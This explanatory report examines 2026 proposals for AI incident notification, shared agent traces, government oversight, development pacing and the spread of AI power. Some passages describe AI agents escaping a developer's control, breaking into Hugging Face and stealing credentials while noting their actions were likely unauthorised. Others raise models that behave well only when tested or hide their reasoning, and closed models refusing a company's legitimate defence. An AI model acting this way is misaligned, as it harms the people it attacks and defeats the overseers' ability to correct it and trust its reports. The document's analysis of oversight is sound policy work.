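Amodei's notification system would need governments to warn each other, as they have for decades about nuclear accidents and disease. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a government to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first notice gives the accident's nature, time and place, and further information follows.

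Under the nuclear convention, a country must warn others when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety, whatever the accident's rating on the seven-level scale. This duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although governments may report them voluntarily. An AI agreement would probably have a similar gap, because few governments would promise to tell rivals about failures in their military systems.

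The World Health Organization's rules are more precise. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international public health emergency. For most events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
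- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country has to report the event. This test is useful because officials can apply it before they know how bad an event will become.

A version for AI might have three questions: Was the harm serious? Was the behaviour unexpected? Could it affect other countries? If two yes answers were enough, the Australian case would qualify, because the agent's behaviour was unexpected and it entered another government's system, even though the data was harmless. The July break-in would probably qualify too, since Hugging Face is a Franco-American company and the agents took credentials from its servers in four regions. This test would cover cases that arguably fall outside California's definition, and it would add little work because a notification can be a few lines long.

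Both systems also require every country to keep a contact point that other governments or the international body can reach at any hour. OpenAI, by contrast, warned Australia by writing to a generic email address. A shared list of AI contact points would be among the easiest parts of Amodei's proposal to carry out, and countries could draw it up without agreeing on anything else.

The comparison is weakest on detection. Sweden could measure Soviet fallout, and doctors anywhere can recognise a new disease, but Australia's security agencies failed to spot the agent before OpenAI told them about it. Governments will often need a company's report before they can warn others about an AI incident, so the notifications Amodei asked for would depend on the kind of company reports Altman asked for. Those reports would also work less well without the notifications.

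A deadline also cannot make a government honest. In December 2019 the World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Countries delay because a warning can hurt their trade and reputation, and a country with a leading AI industry would have the same reason to delay. This problem will also affect the narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September.

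### One definition, and full records of what agents did

Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Under the present rules, the same event could be an incident for the OECD, a serious breach in the EU and not reportable in California. A company that operates worldwide has to work out separately how each one classifies the event while it is still trying to stop its AI agents.

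But a shared definition can still leave out important incidents. California, New York and Illinois already use the same one, and it arguably misses the most important case of 2026. An international definition would be even harder to correct, since many governments would have to agree to every change, and they might settle on the narrowest wording that all of them could accept. A broad shared minimum would avoid some of these problems. Every country would collect the same basic facts about the same events, and each could add its own duties. Somebody would also need the authority to update this minimum, as Arnold and Llerena recommend for national laws.

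Clément Delangue, whose company was hacked in July, suggested to the Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, Xinhua reported. A trace is the step-by-step record of what an agent read, wrote and did, often including its written reasoning. On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI's executives, Delangue had called for "radical transparency" and asked the company to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

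Traces are much better evidence than a summary. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with AI in hours rather than days. OpenAI's own traces showed that some agents had written that their actions were probably unauthorised and then carried on. No victim could have seen this from outside. Other developers could search their own records for the same pattern.

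Publishing the records is also dangerous. The July traces contained working attack methods and stolen credentials. Hugging Face saw an advantage in analysing its log on its own machines, because no attack data or credentials had to leave the company. Traces from ordinary use would include customers' private conversations and files. If developers knew that outsiders would read all of a model's reasoning, they might train models to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the traces less useful to everyone.

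Delangue's proposal is easier to defend if the traces go to a few trusted investigators instead of the public, and OpenAI tried something like this in August. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining how the agents had behaved. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

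Their inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the weeks in May when the agents first reached the internet and an internal team noticed. It also took place with OpenAI's agreement. Air accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to recover a flight recorder, and a law based on Delangue's idea could give AI investigators the same right to an agent's traces.

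## What would government oversight of AI companies involve?

Government oversight could range from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to requiring them to get a licence before they build a model. American state laws are near the lighter end, and the EU's AI Act goes further. Altman and Amodei both want more oversight than the United States has now, although a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn was weaker than what Amodei had proposed in public.

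Both men told the Security Council that a few companies should not set the limits on AI by themselves. According to ABC News, Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments had to shape them. Even a company that judged the risks perfectly would be imposing them on people who had no say. It would also be judging its own product, and would lose money whenever it decided that a model was too dangerous to sell.

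In June, Amodei wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust entirely to governments or to companies, and that both needed checks on their power.

### The promises to slow down

On 12 September, eleven days before the Council met, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, agreed the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

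Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast. The July agents were far from capable of this, and most of their actions failed.

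Under Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing", companies could keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides, but he thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

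In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. But both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within about a week of the September calls. Altman and Amodei had not set conditions for slowing down, so neither release broke a promise, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were keeping their word.

Anthropic made its promise more specific on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

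These steps would probably delay AI progress only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effect with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a 14-day wait applied to every improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

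The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing Anthropic to a driver who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

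### Is the race the companies' own choice?

Bengio blamed the companies for the race and rejected the claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc.

Altman answered that OpenAI did not believe a race with competitors prevented it from slowing down, and that beating them was no reason for rash decisions. If that is right, OpenAI can't use competition as an excuse for releasing a model too early.

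Amodei has put more emphasis on the difficulty of acting alone. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but says that some useful forms of cooperation are legally difficult and need government support. American competition law, for instance, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. In November, he wrote that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

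Bengio is right that each company can slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in August. But if its rivals carry on, frontier AI development continues, and the company may lose customers to them. This is the best argument for a law, which can bind every company at once. The agreement of 12 September weakens the companies' excuse for not slowing down, since each of the four largest laboratories now knows that the other three say they want to go more slowly.

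### Published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection

The lightest form of oversight requires a company to publish a safety framework that states which dangers it tests for, which results would require stronger safeguards and who makes that decision. Outsiders can then criticise the framework, and an authority can fine the company for ignoring it. But because the company writes its own rules, it can comply fully with a weak framework and still release a dangerous model.

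California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such frameworks from developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so the embarrassment of a violation may deter companies more than the fine.

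Anthropic supported these laws because it thought detailed rules would be premature. Amodei argued that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and that disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later. In Anthropic's own voluntary framework, he said, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks were missing. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

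Whistleblower protection helps an authority find out what a company has left out of its published documents. California forbids large developers from punishing staff who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

This protection works only if an employee sees the problem and recognises its importance. That is far from certain, because OpenAI overlooked the warning signs in May. Employees outside the safety teams may also not be covered by California's special protection, although the state's general employment law covers anyone who reports a legal violation.

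### Audits and government tests

Independent auditors can check whether a company follows its published framework by examining records and interviewing staff, which the public can't do. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

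Annual audits are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a company could release two or three generations of models between audits. The first Illinois audits will also come more than a year after Amodei told the Council that AI might match "a country of geniuses" within one or two years. The embedded evaluators he prefers would always be inside the company, so they could notice a problem in time for staff to fix it, but they might also grow too friendly with the people they are supposed to check.

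In June, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers arrive sooner. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators to do so. At present, the American and British governments test frontier models only by agreement with the companies.

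Making tests mandatory would extend them to companies that now refuse to cooperate, but it would not improve the tests. An agent that recognises a test could still behave well during it and misbehave afterwards. A threshold based on computing power would also miss a capable model that a developer had trained with less computing power than the threshold.

### Power to block a model, and licensing

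Tests have little effect if a company may ignore the results. An authority with the power to block a model can stop its release or order the company to withdraw it. The hard choices are how much evidence the authority needs before it acts and whether its power covers models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The EU already has such a power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests on a model, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's code of practice asks signatories to use independent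 evaluators in most cases. However, it is doubtful whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

None of the three US state laws gives an authority a comparable power. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had this rule removed from the final law.

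Licensing, which Bengio asked the Council for, is the strictest form of oversight. The main difference from a power to block is that the company must show a model is safe before going ahead, whereas under a power to block it may go ahead until an authority shows the model is dangerous. The two rules might lead to the same decisions for a mature technology, but for frontier AI they would often lead to opposite ones, because nobody can yet prove that a model is safe or, in many cases, that it is dangerous.

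Like Bengio, Amodei compares AI with aircraft and medicines. He wants AI rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator. That agency runs a licensing system, in which it must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can fly passengers in it, but Amodei proposes mandatory tests for AI and a power to block models.

The main practical objection to licensing is that it could be too slow. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then. An AI authority could work much faster than a drug regulator because it wouldn't have to wait for clinical trials, but it would still need an agreed standard of safety. Aviation regulators developed theirs over decades, largely by investigating crashes. Licensing could also miss a developer that trains a model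 in secret or in a country that doesn't require a license.

Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful AI systems might one day resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, and could then need tougher rules than he was proposing.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On the day Amodei published his September essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft included both the tests and the power to block models, but made that power very hard to use.

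According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

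The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

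If the draft had been law in July, the Hugging Face break-in would have been the right kind of incident, because the agents responsible had escaped OpenAI's control. But the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt, so the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that a much worse incident was imminent. It would probably have failed, since OpenAI itself was still working out what had happened.

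Outside evaluators would check companies' models, as they would under the FRONTIER Act, a bill Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Anthropic's draft, though, would let evaluators certify themselves. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the company they assessed could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The ban on result-dependent fees would not prevent this, because a company could hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

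The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would override mostly the same laws, including California's, New York's and Illinois's. Anthropic's draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

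The Commerce Department also could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI audits, argued that a federal law replacing state laws should at least be able to evolve. This rigidity seems a particularly serious fault in a bill from a company that expects AI to change so much in a year or two. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

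Anthropic had some reason to fear an official who could block its products without a judge's approval. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. But the draft could have protected companies from abuse and still let the court give weight to the evaluators' findings.

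Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said within days that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that some congressional offices had asked for legal language, and that his team had gone beyond its task and written a complete document. He maintained that Anthropic's position had not changed.

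The table compares the draft with Amodei's two main statements on federal law.

| Proposal | Who would check the models | Who could block a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | The government, if it finds an unacceptable risk in light of outside tests | Not addressed |
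| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators that register but need no licence | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Government agencies, or evaluators that they license | The government, through a defined administrative process that also covers internal training and use | States may go further in most areas |

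The November essay answered most of the critics' main points. It called for licensed evaluators and said that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. But an essay is easier to change than a bill, so the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what it wants.

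### What OpenAI supports

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed considerably. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill, which the governor vetoed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to exempt AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily partnered with the federal government.

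By September 2026, OpenAI wanted binding national rules and supported state laws in the meantime. That position leaves open whether it would want a federal law to replace the state laws. Altman has promised outside evaluators the kind of access to OpenAI that Anthropic offers. OpenAI has drawn less criticism than Anthropic over the details of federal law, but Anthropic's critics had a complete draft to examine.

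### The case against strict oversight

The most common objection is that regulation slows innovation. A rule that delays a dangerous model by three months also delays any good it would have done, for instance in medical research. Amodei acknowledges this trade-off, but argues that AI now belongs with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy and can kill many people if companies design them badly. Countries regulate all three and still benefit from them. Such delays are much easier to justify for the few models at the frontier than for the thousands of ordinary products built on older ones.

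Regulators may also know too little to make good decisions. AI companies have most of the experts, the computing power and the information about their own models. Amodei proposes that specialised private evaluators do the technical work under government supervision. Government bodies can also build expertise, as Britain's AISI has shown with tests that frontier developers take seriously. Under either approach, governments still need officials who understand the results well enough to overrule a company.

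Rules can also go out of date. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology and may not fit future models. Amodei mentions a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This is a good reason to let an agency update the technical rules, but it doesn't justify having no rules, because by the time the effects are certain, they may be hard to manage.

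Amodei doesn't think legal liability alone can ensure safety. Courts award damages after the harm, and a company could not pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. He still wants to keep liability, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Some opponents of new rules think liability is enough, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful.

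Another argument against rules that slow American companies is competition with China, which President Trump has cited in rejecting global regulation. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, especially if it restricts exports of advanced chips. Lifland doubts the lead is long enough, because he thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Getting that much time would require an agreement with China as well as a national law. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate the agreement.

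A government could misuse the power to block models, perhaps to punish a company that criticised it or help a favoured competitor. Amodei's defined administrative process is meant to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions, and courts could review the government's decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He would still give governments this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's safety against their own interests.

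## Why did they warn of power in too few hands, and would their proposals spread it?

Altman warned the Security Council that AI could put power in too few hands. Amodei spoke there mainly about misuse and loss of control, but his essays discuss concentrated power at greater length. Most of the two men's proposals would give governments more information about AI companies, and some would give governments more authority over them. The proposals would do little to give anyone else an AI system as strong as those of Altman's and Amodei's companies.

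### What each man said

Altman told the Council that increasingly autonomous AI could "concentrate power in too few hands", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to "impose their worldview on everyone else". These worries are separate, because a company that kept the strongest model to itself for years would hold power that no voter had given it, even if it never pushed a political view on anybody.

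Altman had been raising the subject since at least August, when Wheatley (2026) reported it in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. TechRadar quoted him in the title of *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. At the Council, according to Xinhua's summary, he offered three principles: people must stay at the centre of decisions about AI, the benefits of science and growth should be "by people and for people", and AI should help individuals realise their potential. These are hard to object to, partly because they leave open who would own the models.

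There is less evidence of what Amodei told the Council on this point. Borenstein and Peltz reported that both men called for spreading AI's power, but did not quote Amodei. In Xinhua's account, it was Bengio who named concentration of power as a major threat. Amodei probably mentioned the subject without making it a main theme.

Amodei's essays show that he takes the risk of concentrated power seriously. In January he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). In June he described "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". He thinks intelligence brings such large returns, and AI is improving so fast, that somebody could gain enormous power before courts, legislatures or voters could react.

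Amodei warned that companies, too, could concentrate power. His examples were the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, when American industrialists had great influence over politicians, and the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army. Altman's warning was mostly about who makes decisions, while Amodei's was also about force.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Even a dictator depends on many people who could refuse to cooperate. When right-wing officers seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored their orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, another coup failed after three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

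Amodei argued that a fully automated drone army might carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers would refuse. Machines already make some of the decisions such an army would make. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that in August a Russian drone, seemingly using AI, chose a target on its own and killed three Ukrainians. One drone is far less than an army that needs nobody to build, fuel or repair it, but a ruler would only have to replace enough people to make the refusals of the rest ineffective.

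Surveillance used to need a large staff too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and many more informants. Amodei worries that AI could analyse widely available information about every citizen and infer the most private details of their lives. That would need far fewer employees, so fewer people could object or leak.

In the economic version of the argument, workers' strikes matter because employers and governments need their labour. Amodei expects AI to bring very fast growth and possibly lasting job losses, and suggests income support or capital accounts for everyone if that happens. These could keep people out of poverty but would not restore the bargaining power that comes from being able to stop work.

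He also gives evidence for the opposite view, noting that teams of a few people are already building businesses with revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars. AI may therefore help more people start companies while reducing the number of people those companies employ. The new businesses would also depend on whoever supplied their AI.

### A lead that grows

AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, so a small lead could become a large one. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its next generation of models, and each new generation halves the time needed for the one after. A rival follows the same schedule six months later. After 18 months, the leader has finished two generations and the rival one. After 22.5 months, the leader has finished four and the rival still only one, so the rival is three generations behind even though it is still only six months behind in time.

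The example leaves out most of what slows research down. Developers have to wait for chips, and some experiments can't be sped up. Rivals also catch up faster by copying published ideas and hiring each other's staff.

AI already helps to build new models, but the gaps between the leading companies have not clearly widened. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to complete AISI's earlier cyber range, and OpenAI's models later solved the harder one, Zero Energy. AISI's published results for Zero Energy cover only OpenAI models, so they don't show which company was ahead. Still, if early leads were already growing rapidly, OpenAI should have found it harder to solve Zero Energy.

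Amodei thinks the effect could be decisive for countries. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that could assign, for example, 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. This illustration doesn't show how large the advantage would be, but it does reflect a real difference between AI and people. A government could reassign AI workers in a day but would need decades to educate 10 million engineers.

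### The price of computing power

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 69 million chip-hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or serving customers. Buying 100,000 of the chips, enough to finish within a month, would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each. Few companies, universities or governments can spend that much on something that may be out of date within a year.

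The supply of chips is even more concentrated, since TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Whoever can restrict that supply can influence who builds frontier models. Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* that Altman presents the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarian states, and that Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips.

In his June essay, Amodei proposes that democracies use that control by forming a coalition, sharing chips and chip-making equipment with each other, and denying them to adversaries. He wants membership to be so attractive that the whole world eventually joins, with each member keeping authority over its own affairs. Until then, the plan would deliberately concentrate AI in one group of countries. Amodei argues that it matters which governments are ahead because AI could make autocratic repression permanent.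 China, or a poor country that met none of the coalition's standards, could hardly see this as a plan for spreading power.

AI abilities become cheaper to reproduce over time because better methods let developers use less computing. Older abilities therefore spread widely, even while a few companies control the newest ones. How worrying this concentration is depends on how much more the newest models can do than older ones.

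### One supplier for millions of people

A company that runs a popular AI system can change the answers every user gets, all at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were absurd. A slight bias in how a system described a candidate or a law would be much harder to spot.

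A supplier can also decide what its customers may do. During the July break-in, Hugging Face asked closed AI models for help against OpenAI's agents, and they refused, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). The models' safeguards could not distinguish a company defending its own servers from someone attacking them. Other companies' earlier decisions, though not meant to harm Hugging Face, limited what it could do in an emergency, and it could not change them in time.

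### Delangue's case for open models

Delangue drew a different lesson from that experience than Altman or Amodei might have. In Goodtech's account of his speech, the main danger is that a handful of private companies hold the strongest AI and everybody else depends on them, and he proposes open models as the remedy.

Delangue told the Council that open-source AI helped his team fight off the attack (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). Goodtech, which favours open source, identifies the model as a version of GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai and optimised by the chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face could run it on its own machines, so no supplier could refuse the request or withdraw the model halfway through.

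Other supporters of open models care more about independence than about hacking. One speaker at a UN roundtable on open-source AI said countries could use it to pool expertise and build shared models that each could adapt to its own needs, according to the transcript in the UN's *D4SD Hub*. A health ministry, for instance, could adapt a model to a local language that an American company had no commercial reason to support.

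Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio in 2018, goes further than Delangue. He said that most human extinction scenarios are invented and that the concrete danger is concentrated technological power, according to G20 Interfaith's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. He also said that today's language models are not yet smart, and so not dangerous. That is hard to accept after AISI's Zero Energy test. But his worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on that claim, and if anything it is more serious if the models are dangerous.

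The July attack is good evidence that defenders need models that will help them. It is weaker evidence that those models have to be open, because companies can offer fuller access to defenders they have vetted, as OpenAI does. Vetting would have to happen before an attack, since a company under attack can't wait for approval. Vetting also leaves the supplier to decide who counts as a defender.

Open models do not remove the cost of computing power either. Delangue acknowledged this in July, when he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, enough to run about 5,700 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour. Goodtech also reports that Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face. If so, the leading supplier of AI chips now owns the best-known platform for sharing open models, which adds to the concentration that the open-model movement opposes.

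### Open models also help attackers

If an open model could break into networks as cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a criminal group could make 100 attempts for less than $17,000. The group would face no safeguards or vetting, and no company would be watching for suspicious requests. Real networks may be better defended than AISI's simulation, but the group could try many and would need to get into only one.

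Openness might still be worth the risk in cybersecurity. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws in their own software, and attackers can't exploit a flaw once defenders have repaired it. The benefit goes mainly to organisations that install repairs quickly, so hospitals and small towns with old computers would probably suffer first. Developers could reduce this harm by giving defenders a model some months before publishing it.

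A software flaw can be repaired quickly, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, and one successful biological attack could kill a great many people in the meantime. A developer can leave dangerous biological information out of a model's training data, which makes the model less useful to an attacker, but a skilled user might add some of it back. Nobody can recall a published model, so the developer has to judge its dangers correctly before publishing it.

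Governments that would use AI to repress people can also get open models. A small dictatorship that could never train a frontier model could download a good one and use it to read its citizens' messages. Open access would then reduce the companies' control over AI in that country but give its government more power over the people.

Delangue is right that unequal access is a danger in itself, and Altman's and Amodei's proposals do little about it. His remedy, opening models, works best for those some way behind the frontier, whose risks testers have had time to study. The argument for opening the strongest models is much weaker, particularly if they could help someone make a biological weapon.

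### Do the rules favour the companies that ask for them?

Altman and Amodei lead two of the companies whose power they warn about, so it is reasonable to ask what they would gain from their proposals. Goodtech accuses the makers of closed models of using talk of catastrophe to seek rules that would ban open ones. That does not match what Altman asked of the Council, which was for standards that also suit open models.

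A standard could exclude open models without mentioning them, for example by requiring every developer to monitor how people use its model and to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because their models run on computers they control, but a developer that has published its model can do neither. Altman wants standards to be neutral, and whether they are will depend on requirements like these.

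The cost of complying is the more familiar complaint. If tests, reports and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is a quarter of revenue for a company with $20 million in revenue, but 1% at $500 million and 0.025% at $20 billion. This is a good reason to exempt small companies, and the main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A threshold based on computing power, which Amodei prefers, would also spare most start-ups. For a developer that can afford a $139 million training run, another $5 million would add less than 4% to that cost.

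Delays could hurt a newcomer more than fees would. An established company can sell its previous model while an authority examines the next one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. If the newcomer spends $30 million a month, a three-month review costs it $90 million. An authority could limit the damage by setting deadlines for its reviews and giving priority to companies' first models.

The two companies' record doesn't fit an aim of crushing small competitors, which would have given them reason to support the most expensive rules available. OpenAI opposed a California bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits, and Anthropic's draft bill was less strict than the rules Amodei proposed in his own essays. The greater risk seems to be that large companies will help write rules too weak to constrain them.

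Companies can also abuse the process of writing a standard. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued the largest of the steel-pipe makers and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. AI companies have most of the experts on AI testing, so they will have a large part in writing the standards for it. Governments could at least make sure that the companies don't also have a majority of the votes.

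### The antitrust lawsuit

By late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google faced an antitrust lawsuit in the United States, according to an Open Magazine headline that included the question "AI Safety or Collusion?" The wording suggests a dispute over cooperation on safety. The lawsuit is an accusation and doesn't by itself show that the companies broke the law.

Under American antitrust law, a private party harmed by an agreement that unreasonably restricts competition can collect three times its losses. If rival companies agreed to release fewer or weaker models, customers might pay more for less, whatever the companies' motives.

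Safety is a poor defence for an agreement of that kind. In the 1970s an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public, and that anyone who thinks it is should ask Congress to change the law.

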